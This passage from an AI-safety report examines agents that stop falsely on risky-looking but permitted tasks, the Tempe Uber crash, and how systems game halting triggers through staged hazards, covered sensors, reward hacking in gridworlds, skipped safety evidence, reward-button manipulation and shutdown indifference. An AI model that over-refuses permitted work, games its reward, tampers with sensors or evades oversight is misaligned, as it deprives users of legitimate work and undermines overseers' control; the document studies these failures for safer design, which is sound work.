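| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 0.45 to 0.41 | 0.78 to 0.81 |

GPT-5 ended up almost as safe as Claude 4 Sonnet while quitting a sixth as often, so a model can be safe without quitting frequently. The average loss in helpfulness was small partly because some models hardly ever quit. For the six proprietary models, the average loss was 0.10. Most models also had little helpfulness to lose, because their scores started near 1, which means there was only a small chance that the agent had done what the user wanted.

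This experiment provides good evidence that many agents will stop when told to, but very little evidence about false stops. Every scenario contained a risk by design, and the simulator was set up to make failures more likely. The safety score penalises only risky actions that the agent carries out, so an agent that quit every task immediately would score a perfect 3.

Suppose that 1 in 100 of an agent's ordinary tasks is risky, and that it quits 72% of the risky ones. If it also quits 5% of the safe tasks, 87% of its stops happen on safe tasks. If it quits only 0.1% of the safe tasks, that share falls to 12%. A test made entirely of risky scenarios would give the same result in both cases.

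### Tests that include safe tasks

Researchers have since built tests that pair dangerous tasks with safe ones. *AgentBoundary* (Yang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,000 sets of four related tasks that use the same tools and similar steps. In each set, one task looks risky but the agent has permission to do it, and another looks routine but involves something forbidden. For example, an agent might have permission to delete test records in one task, while a similar clean-up in another would delete somebody else's records. The agent often finds out which kind of task it has only after it has started.

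| System | Risky-looking permitted tasks completed | Routine-looking forbidden tasks handled safely |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 28.7% | 99.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40.4% | 99.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 58.7% | 99.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.1% | 97.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, "uncensored" version | 90.2% | 66.4% |

Most of the stronger models' failures on permitted tasks are probably false stops, not signs of inability. In the last row, an uncensored version of a fairly small model completed 90.2% of these tasks, so they should be well within GPT-5.5's ability. The stronger models seem to react more to how risky a task looks than to whether it is allowed.

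The less cautious of the two Qwen models completed more permitted tasks and more forbidden ones, as expected. But differences in caution can't explain all the results in the table, because Kimi K3 was as safe as GPT-5.5 and completed twice as many permitted tasks. Yang and colleagues also trained a small add-on that revises an agent's reasoning just before it acts, using what the agent has learned during the task. Across ten systems, the add-on raised completion of permitted tasks by an average of 18.2 percentage points and safety on forbidden ones by 5.4. Changing the threshold for stopping can't improve both figures, so the add-on must have helped the agents recognise danger better. This is the most encouraging result so far for reducing false stops without accepting more harm.

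*BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in longer tasks, averaging 14.7 turns. GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly refused 7% of the time and completed something unsafe 2% of the time. Mistral Large 3 did worse on both, at 33% and 58%. Across the 13 models, those that made more of one error generally made more of the other, as one would expect if models differ mainly in how well they recognise danger. Asif and colleagues call these results preliminary.

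The models in *BLINDSPOT* wrongly refused between 7% and 33% of the time, while most of the systems in *AgentBoundary* failed more than half of the permitted tasks that were designed to look alarming. A false-stop rate therefore depends on the tasks as well as the system, and engineers can't assume that a rate measured on a benchmark will hold in a hospital. In biology, *RefusalBench* (2026) found that three models refused more than half of the prompts written to be legitimate research requests. GPT-5.5 refused 57.9% of these but only 51.9% of borderline ones, so its refusals didn't follow the level of risk.

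One false stop may also make others more likely. *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026) gave models ordinary tasks after placing examples of earlier refusals in their context. With 20 refusals in context, Llama-3.1-8B refused 14.8% of the ordinary tasks, up from none. Qwen3-30B-A3B's refusal rate barely changed, reaching 0.8%.

Counting only a model's written refusals would overestimate how often it stops when acting as an agent. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) compared models' written answers with their use of software tools on 2,304 prompts. Models often refused an unsafe request in writing but carried it out when they had the tools. They did this with up to 66% of the requests they had refused in chat.

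Training can reduce false stops. According to *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026), GPT-4o and GPT-5 never refused harmful agent tasks until researchers gave them an explicit safety check and a refusal action. The models then refused more than 90% of harmful tasks, but also some harmless ones. Training a smaller model, Phi-4, to use the same method lowered its refusal rate on harmless tasks from 43% to 19%. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) reports that models trained on the reasons for refusing, without the refusal statement itself, made fewer false refusals with no consistent loss of safety.

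### Asking, slowing down and helping in part

False stops matter less when the system loses less from each one. The hospital robot can slow down or wait instead of shutting down. Suppose slowing down loses it 1 point and removes nine-tenths of the danger, while waiting two minutes loses it 1.9 points and removes all of the danger.

| Response | Value given up | Expected harm | Best when p is |
|---|---|---|---|
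| Drive on | 0 | p × 10,000 | below about 0.011% |
| Slow down | 1 | p × 1,000 | between 0.011% and 0.09% |
| Wait two minutes | 1.9 | 0 | above 0.09% |
| Shut down | 10 | 0 | never, unless waiting doesn't help |

After an alarm, p is 0.98%, so the robot waits. Over a million trips, it now loses about 19,200 points from stopping instead of 100,980, although the number of false stops is the same. The robot would still need to shut down if, for example, its brakes were failing.

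A system can also ask a person. *The Concept of Action Criticality in AI Safety* (Spielberg and Azaria, 2021) proposes an agent that asks permission only for actions whose "criticality", a number from 0 to 1 that measures potential harm, is above a threshold. To set the threshold, engineers ask people to label sample actions by whether they would want the agent to ask first. The engineers then choose the highest threshold that still catches, say, 95% of the actions that need permission.

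This method controls how many dangerous actions the agent misses, but not how many false alarms it raises. Spielberg and Azaria find that acceptable. Their model might give adding detergent to the laundry the same danger rating as adding it to a salad, because detergent is a dangerous substance, and the agent would then ask a silly question. This wastes much less than a refusal, but people who get a hundred such questions a day may start to approve everything without reading it. Spielberg and Azaria didn't build a model to test this. Asking also doesn't help when there is no time to wait for an answer, such as when a child runs out two metres ahead.

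Bonagiri and colleagues call quitting a coarse response and want agents that can choose between asking for clarification, asking for permission and ending the task. Their test does not clearly separate these options, since the agent that "quit" the Bitcoin transfer did so by asking the user a question. This is closer to pausing than to shutting down, which may help explain why quitting reduced helpfulness so little.

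Partial answers make false stops harder to count. In *RefusalBench*, models refused 30.2% of all requests and answered another 15.8% only in part. Counting partial answers and failures to respond as refusals raises the rate to 47.3%. Whether a partial answer should count as a false stop depends on whether the researcher needed what the model left out.

### The crash in Tempe

In March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The report by the US National Transportation Safety Board describes how an attempt to prevent false stops also prevented the car from stopping when it needed to.

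The car's sensors first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and with each switch it discarded the record of her earlier movements. It also didn't account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. As a result, it didn't predict that she would enter the car's path until 1.2 seconds before the impact.

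The software then did nothing for a second. Uber had programmed it to hold back whenever it detected an emergency that called for very hard braking, so that it could check the hazard or the human operator could take over. Uber told investigators it feared that false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently. The car travelled about 19 metres in that second, and the software then calculated that it could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limit. Uber hadn't designed it to brake hard just to reduce the force of a crash, so it sounded an alert and planned to slow down gently. The car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour.

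The fear of false alarms was reasonable. In 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's test vehicles in autonomous mode, another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The report doesn't attribute these collisions to false braking, but they suggest that braking hard without reason could get someone hurt. That danger belongs in the q × K term of the stopping rule.

Uber's delay applied to the hazards that needed the hardest braking, which leave the least time to react, whereas a good filter would remove the alarms least likely to be real. Uber also relied on the operator to act during the delay, but the system didn't alert her when it began. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up only about a second before the impact. Uber had also disabled the automatic emergency braking built in by the car's manufacturer, Volvo, because the two companies' radars could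 interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, its system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three.

The delay was only one of several causes. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road, and that Uber's poor safety practices contributed. Braking 1.2 seconds before the impact could have made the crash less severe, but avoiding it would have required harder braking than the software allowed. Recognising the woman better in the four seconds before that would have helped far more. When Uber simulated the crash with later software, the car identified her as a pedestrian and began to brake more than four seconds before the original impact.

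Uber later removed the delay and reported no increase in false alarms. This is only weak evidence that the delay had been unnecessary, because by then the company had lowered its top testing speed from 45 to 25 miles per hour and improved how the software tracked people.

### What would settle the question

Engineers can measure false alarms in a few thousand ordinary trips, but measuring missed dangers takes many more. If a detector catches all of the first 300 real dangers it meets, they can be about 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1%. If there is one danger in every 10,000 trips, meeting 300 takes 3 million trips on average. A single robot making 100 trips a day would need 82 years, and a fleet of 100 robots about ten months.

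Staging dangers would be quicker, but engineers tend to stage the ones they have already thought of and may overlook others, such as a child in a dinosaur costume. The best test would mix staged dangers into ordinary work. A group of hospitals could do this for a year, using robots with different detector settings. They would need to record every miss, every false stop and any harm the stops caused. They would also need to record how often staff switched the detector off, which none of the tests of language models measures.

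For language-model agents, a comparable trial would mix the matched tasks of *AgentBoundary* into ordinary work in realistic proportions and let people turn the safeguard off. If false stops fell only when misses rose, designers would have to trade usefulness against safety. If false stops and misses fell together, as they did with Yang's add-on in the benchmark, false stops would be an engineering problem that better recognition can reduce. A slow robot in a corridor loses only two minutes to a false alarm, so its detector would not have to be especially good to be worth having.

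## Whether the system will game the trigger

A detector that passes every test can still fail once a robot's reward depends on it, because the robot may be able to influence what it detects. Trigger gaming means causing, faking, avoiding or hiding the trigger to get more reward. For example, a robot has a reason to set off alarms if it is rewarded for stopping, and to prevent them if it is penalized for continuing after one.

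### Staged hazards and covered lenses

Suppose the hospital's engineers give the robot 1 point each time it pauses for a hazard, and then let it continue its delivery. The robot could push a laundry trolley into its own path, pause, move the trolley aside and drive on. If it did this 20 times, it would earn 20 points for the pauses and 10 for the delivery, three times what it would earn by driving straight to the ward. Because the robot can pause repeatedly, even a small bonus for each pause can add up to more than the task is worth. A bonus for shutting down can also be too large, but the robot can collect it only once per run.

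Discounting doesn't solve this. With a discount factor of 0.9 per minute, a one-minute pause lowers the value of an imminent delivery from 10 to 9, which cancels the bonus. But a ten-second pause lowers it by less than 0.2, so the robot would stage short hazards instead.

If the detector responds only to people, the robot can't earn the reward by braking for a trolley. It would have to find people to brake for, perhaps by driving close to visitors and stopping at the last moment, which would endanger the people the reward is meant to protect.

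The engineers could instead penalise the robot for driving on during an alarm. Alarms no longer earn it anything, so it has no reason to stage them, but every alarm now delays a delivery. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a child in the corridor, the camera never misses one, and a robot that drives on has a 30% chance of hitting the child. Waiting for the child to pass loses 1.9 points. The robot's average reward depends on what the engineers penalise:

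| Penalty of 1,000 for | Lens clear | Lens covered |
|---|---|---|
| Driving on during an alarm | 9.98 | 10 |
| Hitting a child | 9.98 | 7 |

With the first penalty, the robot scores more points with tape over its lens. It gains only 0.02 a trip, but one strip of tape lasts for thousands of trips. A larger penalty wouldn't help, because a robot with a clear lens waits at every alarm and never incurs the penalty. The robot could also do without tape by taking unlit corridors, or any other route where it is unlikely to find out about a danger.

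Information normally can't hurt someone who is deciding alone because, as *Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026) notes, they can always ignore it. But the robot can't ignore an alarm that changes its score. The second penalty makes the camera useful to the robot again, because seeing the child lets it avoid a collision. However, that penalty requires somebody to record each injury, and real injuries are so rare that a robot could learn very little from them. Engineers use triggers partly for that reason.

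A robot that stops learning before it enters the hospital can only repeat tricks it picked up in training. If its simulator has no movable trolleys, it can't learn to stage hazards with them. This guards against gaming fairly well in a simple robot, but less well in a system like the coding model that Højmark and colleagues tested, whose behaviour depended on what it believed the grader would reward. Such a system might work out a new trick from a description of the alarm.

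### Making the robot repay its bonus

Reinforcement learning researchers have dealt with reward farming for decades. In slides on the subject, Klassen (2016) recounts how Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for riding a bicycle towards a goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe a soccer robot that earns a reward for getting the ball as well as for scoring. The robot "vibrates" against the ball and never tries to score.

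Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a way to add such rewards without encouraging farming. Designers give every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. When action a takes the agent from state s to state s′, it receives an extra reward:

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor. Suppose the hospital robot's potential is 1 while it is paused for a hazard and 0 otherwise, with no discounting (γ = 1). It gains 1 when it pauses and loses 1 when it resumes, so 20 staged hazards add 20 − 20 = 0 to its total reward.

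The formula also works with discounting. Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9 per minute and a pause has a potential of 5. The robot gets 4.5 for stopping, loses 0.5 for waiting another minute, and loses 5 when it resumes. After discounting, the total is 4.5 − 0.45 − 4.05 = 0.

Ng and colleagues proved that an extra reward of this form never changes which policy is best. Let Q(s, a) be the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterwards. With the extra reward, this becomes:

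Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

The later potentials cancel out, leaving only the potential of the current state. That potential is the same whatever the agent does next, so the ranking of its actions doesn't change.

This also means that such a bonus can't make stopping worthwhile where it wasn't before. Suppose a robot earns points only for deliveries and has a child ahead of it. It expects to earn 10 points by driving on and 8.1 by waiting. With no discounting and a potential of 5 for being stopped, it gains 5 points when it stops and loses 5 when it resumes, so waiting is still worth 8.1 and the robot drives on. A potential of 1,000 would make no difference. The robot also can't keep the bonus by never resuming, because without discounting the theorem requires the end of the run to have a potential of 0, so the robot loses the bonus when it shuts down.

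A potential-based bonus can still speed up training. If the robot already loses enough points for hitting people that waiting is its best choice, the bonus may help it learn this sooner. But Ng and colleagues also showed that, apart from rescaling the original reward, no other kind of added reward leaves the best policy unchanged in every environment. A halting reward has to change the best policy of a robot that would otherwise drive on, so it can't have this guarantee. Engineers can prevent farming by using a penalty instead of a bonus, but then they have to keep the robot from covering its lens to avoid the penalty.

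### Tracing the paths from action to reward

Some of these incentives are easier to find with a diagram. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, draw arrows from each cause to its effects, starting with the agent's actions and ending with its reward. An agent has an instrumental goal of causing an event if it can cause the event and the event raises its reward. It can have such a goal only for things that lie on a path from one of its actions to its reward. For the hospital robot, three of the paths are:

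- action → trolley in the corridor → camera image → alarm → reward
- action → tape on the lens → camera image → alarm → reward
- action → alarm software → reward

An agent has no reason to influence something for the sake of reward unless the diagram shows a path from the agent's actions, through that thing, to the reward. Even if there is such a path, the diagram alone isn't enough to tell whether the agent has a reason.

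Everitt and colleagues use "tampering" to mean interference with the software reward function. Their main remedy is an agent that judges all its plans by its current reward function. If the robot considers deleting the penalty for driving on during an alarm, it evaluates the whole plan with the penalty still in force, so it gains nothing by deleting it.

The two versions of this remedy behave differently when people want to correct the reward. In one example, an agent is meant to collect diamonds, but its reward function mistakenly favours rocks until it passes a user who corrects it. If the agent considers how the correction would change its later behaviour, it avoids the user and collects rocks. An agent that plans as though it would keep its present goal doesn't avoid the user and ends up collecting diamonds. A hospital that expects to improve its detector would want the second version,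 although the first is better at protecting the reward function from accidents.

A robot might also tape over its camera lens so that it sees no one in the corridor, which Everitt and colleagues call input tampering. They recommend basing the reward on what the agent believes about the world, given everything it has seen and done, instead of on its latest observation. A robot that remembers taping over its lens has no reason to believe the corridor is empty. The method works only if the reward function can interpret the agent's beliefs correctly and the agent's observations sometimes reveal the truth.

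A belief-based trigger may still give the robot a reason to stay ignorant. With its lens covered, the robot still believes there is a 1% chance of a child. If the penalty applies only when the estimate exceeds 5%, the robot can drive blind without incurring it. If the penalty is proportional to the estimated risk of a collision, the robot loses 0.01 × 0.3 × 1,000 = 3 points by driving blind, and does better with a clear lens. So engineers should avoid a sharp threshold in the reward, even if they need one for the brake.

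Using a separate camera to detect hazards can make tampering more likely. If the robot steers by the same camera that sets off the alarm, it has a reason not to cover the lens, because doing so would make it harder to reach the ward. Everitt and colleagues point out that this deterrent disappears when the agent and its reward function use different sensors.

None of this prevents the robot from staging a hazard. When it pushes a trolley into the corridor, the trolley is real, and the camera and alarm are working correctly. Everitt and colleagues exclude this kind of gaming from their analysis and leave open how to specify a good reward.

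One of their ideas is to evaluate an agent by the reward function that people would have given it if it had followed a fixed, safe policy. Engineers might adapt this by rewarding the robot for stopping only when the hazard would have arisen even if the robot had stayed in its charging bay. The robot would then earn nothing for hazards it staged. But it would also earn nothing for stopping when a child ran out to look at it, so the rule would exclude some of the stops that matter most.

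### Guarding the sensor and grading the response

Holtman takes a more physical approach to tampering. In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021), an agent earns reward for paperclips, which a sensor counts. Burglar-alarm sensors create safety zones around the paperclip sensor and the agent's computer, and send a breach signal if any object enters. The reward is:

R = min(M, sensor reading) − β × B × breach signal

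M caps what the agent can earn in each step, however high it drives the reading. When β is above 1, the penalty for even a brief breach that the sensors detect is more than the agent could gain by tampering. With β at 200, tampering is worthwhile only if the chance of detection is below about 0.5%.

*AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020) adds a sacrificial zone. If the agent finds a way to defeat the breach sensors, it earns more by entering this zone first, which would presumably warn people. According to the paper, the main remaining failure is that the agent stages fake scenes in front of its sensor. A hospital could similarly fit its camera with a tamper switch, which would detect tape but not a trolley. Capping rewarded pauses at two per trip would limit the robot to 2 points from staged hazards, but it would also earn nothing for a third pause, even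 for a real hazard.

*An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a car with a reward for stopping. After a passenger tells it to stop, the car earns 2 points for being stationary, loses 50 for keeping or raising its speed, and neither gains nor loses points while braking. The passenger's command triggers the reward, so a car that could frighten its passengers into giving the command would have an incentive to do so.

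*Offline Reinforcement Learning using Human-Aligned Reward Labeling for Autonomous Emergency Braking* (2025) describes a braking system whose reward gives more weight to safety when a pedestrian is on the road, when a pedestrian suddenly disappears from view, or when traffic hides part of a crossing. A hospital robot with a similar reward couldn't improve its score by losing sight of a child. The braking system also learns from recorded data, so it can't experiment with causing hazards during training.

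A system can also respond to every hazard in the same safe-looking way. *PReMind* (2026) uses a reward designed to prevent this when training an assistant to give advice about hazards in images. The assistant gains 0.06 for an adequate action that fits the scene. It loses 0.03 for generic advice and 0.08 for not addressing the hazard, and a further 0.15 if its advice is explicitly harmful. It also loses points for false alarms on safe requests. The researchers checked that policies such as always calling the emergency services, or always telling people to stay still, didn't score well. Human annotations determine which scenes contain a hazard, so the assistant can't create one, although a robot in a corridor can.

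### A person with a reward button

The engineers might leave the decision to a nurse, who presses a reward button whenever the robot has stopped for a good reason. She wouldn't press it if the robot stopped for a trolley she had just watched it push.

In *Reward button alignment*, Byrnes considers an advanced, brain-like AI system that gets its reward when a button is pressed. He expects that after a few presses the system would want the button pressed, much as someone who has tried an addictive drug wants more. The press is conspicuous and comes immediately before every reward, so the system easily learns to value it. A more abstract goal, such as a child's safety, is harder to instil. By the same reasoning, a robot that gets a bonus straight after an automatic alarm may come to value the alarm.

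Byrnes thinks a system like this could do a lot of useful work. Its owner could give it $100,000 and promise to press the button if it turned the money into $1 billion and a year of checks found no wrongdoing. That works until the system can get the button pressed more easily by manipulating people or seizing the button. It then has a reason to do so, and to stop anybody from taking the button back. Byrnes thinks it might try to kill most or all of humanity to prevent that. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) had already warned that an agent has an incentive to coerce or harm a person who decides its reward. Shutdown-seeking systems have a similar reason to manipulate people.

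A commenter doubted that the system would keep wanting the button, since people with addictions often wish they didn't want the drug. Byrnes replied that people have other drives that compete with the addiction, and that his plan would first switch off such drives in the system. He also considers hiding the button, so that the system never sees anyone press it and good work feels satisfying. He still expects such a system to seek power, and he calls reward buttons a terrible plan except perhaps as a temporary stage.

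A delivery robot can't manipulate a nurse in the ways Byrnes fears, so for now her judgement would probably be harder to game than an automatic alarm. But she sees only part of what the robot does, so it could learn to startle visitors where she can't see and then brake when they hurry into her view.

### Gridworlds in 2017 and 2026

Leike and colleagues tested several kinds of gaming in small grids. Each grid has a visible reward, which the agent receives, and a hidden score for what its designers actually want. Three of the tasks resemble trigger gaming:

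- In the tomato task, the agent earns reward for tomatoes that look watered. Putting a bucket over its head makes all of them look watered, much as tape over a lens makes a corridor look empty.
- In the boat race, the agent earns 3 points each time it drives clockwise onto an arrow. It can earn as much by moving back and forth over one arrow as by completing laps, much like a robot that repeatedly stages the same hazard.
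- In the absent supervisor task, the agent loses 30 points for taking a shortcut, but only when a supervisor is present.

Leike and colleagues trained two learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps on each of three tasks, and both learned to game all three. In the off-switch task, A2C learned to press the button that disables interruptions, though this raised its reward by only about 4 points. Rainbow ignored the button, as the theory of safe interruptibility predicts, only after the researchers made it learn from the move the interruption forced instead of the move it had chosen.

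These results were unsurprising, since nothing in either algorithm discouraged gaming. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, repeated the tasks with language models, which might infer what the designers wanted. The models saw each grid as text. The prompt told them which symbol they controlled and which moves they could make, but not the goal or the reward. Four models played 100 episodes of each task, with up to 50 steps per episode. The table gives average scores for two of them:

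| Task | GPT-5-mini, visible reward | GPT-5-mini, hidden score | Qwen3-235B-Thinking, visible reward | Qwen3-235B-Thinking, hidden score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomatoes | 13.3 | 3.4 | 7.8 | 3.8 |
| Absent supervisor | 28.1 | 13.4 | 25.8 | 12.3 |
| Boat race | 9.4 | 12.7 | 24.1 | 48.4 |
| Off-switch | −33.4 | −17.8 | −1.6 | 41.3 |

In the boat race, GPT-5-mini moved back and forth over a single arrow, even after noting that it was doing so, while Qwen completed laps. Qwen also had the highest hidden score in the off-switch task, but because it mistook the interruption tile for an object to collect and walked onto it. After being shut down, it concluded that the object "must have been picked up". Someone looking only at the scores would have wrongly concluded that Qwen accepted interruption.

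This part of the study provides only weak evidence of gaming. Nobody told the models what earned reward, so some of the gap between the two scores may come from confusion. In the tomato task, GPT-5-mini earned about 13 of a possible 55 points, far less than an agent that understood what the bucket did could have earned. In the boat race, telling Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps raised its hidden score from −9.1 to 22.0, but this was still less than half of what Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored without being told.

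The training experiments are more convincing. Çağatan and Zhao trained four smaller Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on four of the tasks. Before training, the models did badly on both the visible reward and the hidden score, with no comparable gap between them. In the boat race, the two largest models learned to move back and forth over one arrow, and reached a visible reward of about 22 with a hidden score near 0. In the absent supervisor task, the largest model reached a visible reward of about 40 and a hidden score of about 25. Scoring individual steps, prompting the models to explore, giving them a longer history and rewarding them for choosing more randomly did not remove the problem.

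Çağatan and Zhao attribute this to poor exploration. The models were competent enough to find a nearby reward straight away, so they kept repeating what earned it and never discovered the intended behaviour. If that is right, a robot could learn to stage hazards before it learned to deliver anything. But the budget ran out before the largest model had finished training on these two tasks, and the researchers didn't train any model on the tomato or off-switch tasks.

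Outside toy environments, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents that attacked Hugging Face during an OpenAI evaluation seemed mainly to be trying to learn how they were scored.

### Whether models choose to look for danger

In the closest experiment to the covered lens, *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?*, Tafveez (2026) asked four language models to decide whether to deploy a system in fields such as healthcare and cybersecurity. Before deciding, a model could choose whether to inspect safety evidence that might reveal a problem. The prompt assigned 100 points to a successful deployment, −150 to a failure after launch, and 0 to cancelling.

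In one part of the study, Tafveez varied what inspection would lead to in 50 scenarios. The models chose to inspect in these shares of cases:

| Condition | GPT-5.5 | o3 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free, no further consequences | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Free, but any problem must be fixed and may delay or cancel the project | 100% | 40% | 100% | 90% |
| Loses 60 points, no further consequences | 33% | 18% | 72% | 32% |

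The second row is the one that resembles the covered lens, because inspecting didn't lower the models' score but could reveal something that stopped the project. Two models always inspected, while o3 declined in 60% of cases. When o3 still had to fix problems but the project could no longer be cancelled, it inspected 86% of the time, so it seems to have been protecting its reward rather than avoiding extra work.

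Other results suggest that the models were not deliberately avoiding the evidence. None of their explanations for skipping it was classified as deliberate ignorance. In the main experiment, the models were more likely to ask for a report when warned that doing so could lead to a mandatory review and cancellation, perhaps because the warning made inspection sound like part of the procedure. However, Tafveez stated the payoffs in the prompt instead of training the models on them. A model that had lost thousands of projects to safety reports might learn to stop opening them.

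### A test of the trigger itself

No published experiment appears to have tested whether a system will game a harm trigger. In the gridworlds, the rewards depend on tomatoes, arrows and goals, and the interruption tile activates half the time whether or not anyone is in danger. Tafveez's models could choose not to look for a problem, but they couldn't create one.

A direct test could use a simulated hospital with movable trolleys, unlit corridors, people who react to the robot, and a camera the robot can cover. Researchers would train identical robots with different rewards: one for deliveries alone, one with a bonus for each pause, one with a penalty for driving on during an alarm, and one with a penalty proportional to the estimated risk. The simulator would keep its own record of every hazard and who caused it. If the robot with the bonus met more hazards than the robot rewarded only for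 deliveries, and had caused the extra ones itself, it would be staging them. If the robot with the alarm penalty missed more real hazards, it would be avoiding the trigger.

The researchers should also vary how many points the system loses for each trick and how capable it is. If more capable systems kept finding new tricks after engineers blocked the old ones, no halting reward that depends on an alarm would be safe to rely on. If the risk-based penalty removed the gaming at every capability level, designers could focus on making the risk estimates accurate.

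A hospital could run a simpler check on its own wards by comparing the robot's alarm log with footage from ceiling cameras that the robot can't reach. If the log shows fewer hazards than the footage, the robot's lens may be faulty or covered. Staged trolleys would appear in both, so someone would also have to check who pushed them.

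## Whether a system that does not mind being shut down is safe

A robot that does not interfere with its alarm can still be dangerous. Exact compensation and training with DReST both aim to make a robot indifferent to being shut down, so that it has no reason to lock a nurse out of the control room. But an indifferent robot also has no reason to report a broken stop button, because reporting it takes a minute away from deliveries and gains the robot nothing.

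Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, start from four requirements that Soares and colleagues set for a system that accepts correction. It should:

- tolerate, and preferably assist, attempts to alter it or turn it off
- not manipulate or deceive its programmers
- tend to repair broken safety measures, or at least report them
- preserve people's ability to correct it, even when it changes itself or builds other systems

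A system that is indifferent to being shut down will tolerate shutdown and has one less motive to manipulate people. But indifference gives it no motive to help with the shutdown, to repair anything or to keep other systems under control.

### What an indifferent robot neglects

The robot with exact compensation has a delivery worth 10. Its shutdown utility is 3 if it stops clear of doorways and −5 if it drives on. Suppose the brakes it uses only for emergency stops have worn out, and a visit to the workshop would delay the delivery by a minute and lower the delivery's value to 9.

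- With serviced brakes, the robot gets 9 if nobody presses the button. If somebody does, it gets 3 for stopping plus a correction of 6, which is also 9.
- With worn brakes, it gets 10 if nobody presses the button. If somebody does, it gets −5 for driving on plus a correction of 15, which is again 10.

The robot therefore skips the workshop. Its designers added the correction to cancel the reward it expects for shutting down, but the correction also cancels what the robot would lose by failing to shut down.

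The same problem arises with machines that the robot sets up to help it. Suppose the robot can program a small cart to carry parcels, and writing a stop routine for the cart takes a minute. The robot leaves the routine out. When a nurse presses the button, the robot stops, but the cart keeps driving towards the child. If the hospital later has the robot set up twenty copies of itself, the robot has no more reason to give them a working stop than it had with the cart.

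Indifference to shutdown also removes a deterrent. Suppose that rushing past visitors gets the robot to the ward a minute sooner, so the delivery is worth 10 instead of 9, but there is a 30% chance that a nurse sees this and switches it off. For a robot rewarded only for deliveries, the expected reward is 7 from rushing and 9 from slowing down, so it slows down. The compensated robot gets 10 from rushing whether or not a nurse stops it, so it rushes. A neutral robot trained with DReST would rush too, because rushing brings more reward if nobody stops it and no less if somebody does. The deterrent was never very good, since an ordinary robot would rush wherever no nurse could see it, but losing it makes the robot behave worse where people are watching.

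These faults are manageable in a simple delivery robot. Hospital staff can test the button every morning and service the brakes themselves, and a robot that can't write software won't build a cart. The faults are much more serious in software agents that maintain their own tools and start other agents to help them.

A variant called causal indifference, which Taylor proposed in 2016, fixes some of these problems. The system adds what its task is worth if nobody presses the button to what its shutdown is worth if somebody does. It calculates both as though somebody outside the situation had set the button, so its own actions can't change how much each case counts. It therefore prepares for a shutdown without trying to influence whether one happens. In the table, a stop that leaves the cart running counts as −5.

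| Robot's choice | Exact compensation | Causal indifference |
|---|---|---|
| Skip the brake service or go | 10 or 9, so it skips | 10 − 5 = 5 or 9 + 3 = 12, so it goes |
| Omit the cart's stop routine or write it | 10 or 9, so it omits it | 10 − 5 = 5 or 9 + 3 = 12, so it writes it |
| Rush past visitors or slow down | 10 or 9, so it rushes | 10 + 3 = 13 or 9 + 3 = 12, so it rushes |

The robot still has no deterrent against rushing because its design deliberately ignores how its conduct affects the nurse's decision. Designers would have to penalise rushing directly, so they would again face the problem of specifying harm.

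### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Carey and Everitt ask what a system would have to do for its off switch to protect people. In their model, the system acts, a human decides whether to request a shutdown, the system responds, and the system and any helpers it has created either shut down or don't. They call a system shutdown instructable if it meets three conditions:

- Obedience: P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1. If the human requests a shutdown (H = 0), the system and its helpers are certain to shut down (S = 0). The "do" means that this must hold even in situations where the human would never actually make the request.
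- Vigilance: the human requests a shutdown whenever, given what they can see, they should expect a worse result from letting the system continue than from shutting it down.
- Caution: E[U if the system shuts down] ≥ 0. Here U is the value of the outcome to the human, and 0 is a neutral result.

Vigilance is unusual among the conditions because the system has to ensure something about the human. Suppose the hospital robot can show a green light that makes people step aside, which raises the value of its delivery by 0.5. The light also reassures the nurses, so they miss half the dangers they would otherwise have stopped. If 1 trip in 100 is dangerous and driving on then does an average of 300 points of harm, the light adds 0.01 × 0.5 × 300 = 1.5 points of harm per trip. A robot that is indifferent to being shut down still turns the light on, because it has no incentive to keep the nurses alert,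 even though it has no incentive to stop them from pressing the button.

Caution rules out systems that would cause harm by being shut down. For example, a robot could obey every order and keep the nurses fully informed, but carry the hospital's entire supply of insulin in a locked hold. A vigilant nurse would leave it running because shutting it down would endanger patients.

Carey and Everitt prove that a system meeting all three conditions gives the human at least a neutral result on average. Utility indifference, the formal version of exact compensation, guarantees only that the system is weakly instructable, a weaker property. Such a system obeys every request that people actually make, but it might not obey one they would never normally make. If nurses never stop the hospital robot while it is charging, it could ignore the button in its charging bay and still count as weakly instructable.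 It would then keep charging even if a new nurse smelled burning there and pressed the button.

The gap matters because people's preferences can change. Carey and Everitt prove that a system leaves people in control after such a change if and only if it is fully obedient and they are vigilant, as long as the change doesn't make them less vigilant.

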